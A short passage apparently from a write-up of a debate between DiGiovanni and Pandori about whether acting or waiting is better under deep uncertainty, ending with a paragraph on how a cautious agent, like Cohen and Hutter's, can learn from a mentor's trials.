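DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction by default, and that other reasons can guide a choice when impartial ones can't. He also argued that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that determine whether an action does more good than harm. And nobody knows T, so it may be impossible to say whether the benefits of learning will outweigh the harm done in the meantime. Pandori accepted the first point but expects that acting will teach people enough to rule out some options. He called this disagreement empirical.

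An agent can also learn from someone else's trials, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does from its mentor. If a mentor tried a project worth 1 in the first simulation, about seven trials would typically give the cautious agent enough data to start acting. But the mentor then takes the risk, and the agent learns nothing about options that the mentor also avoids.
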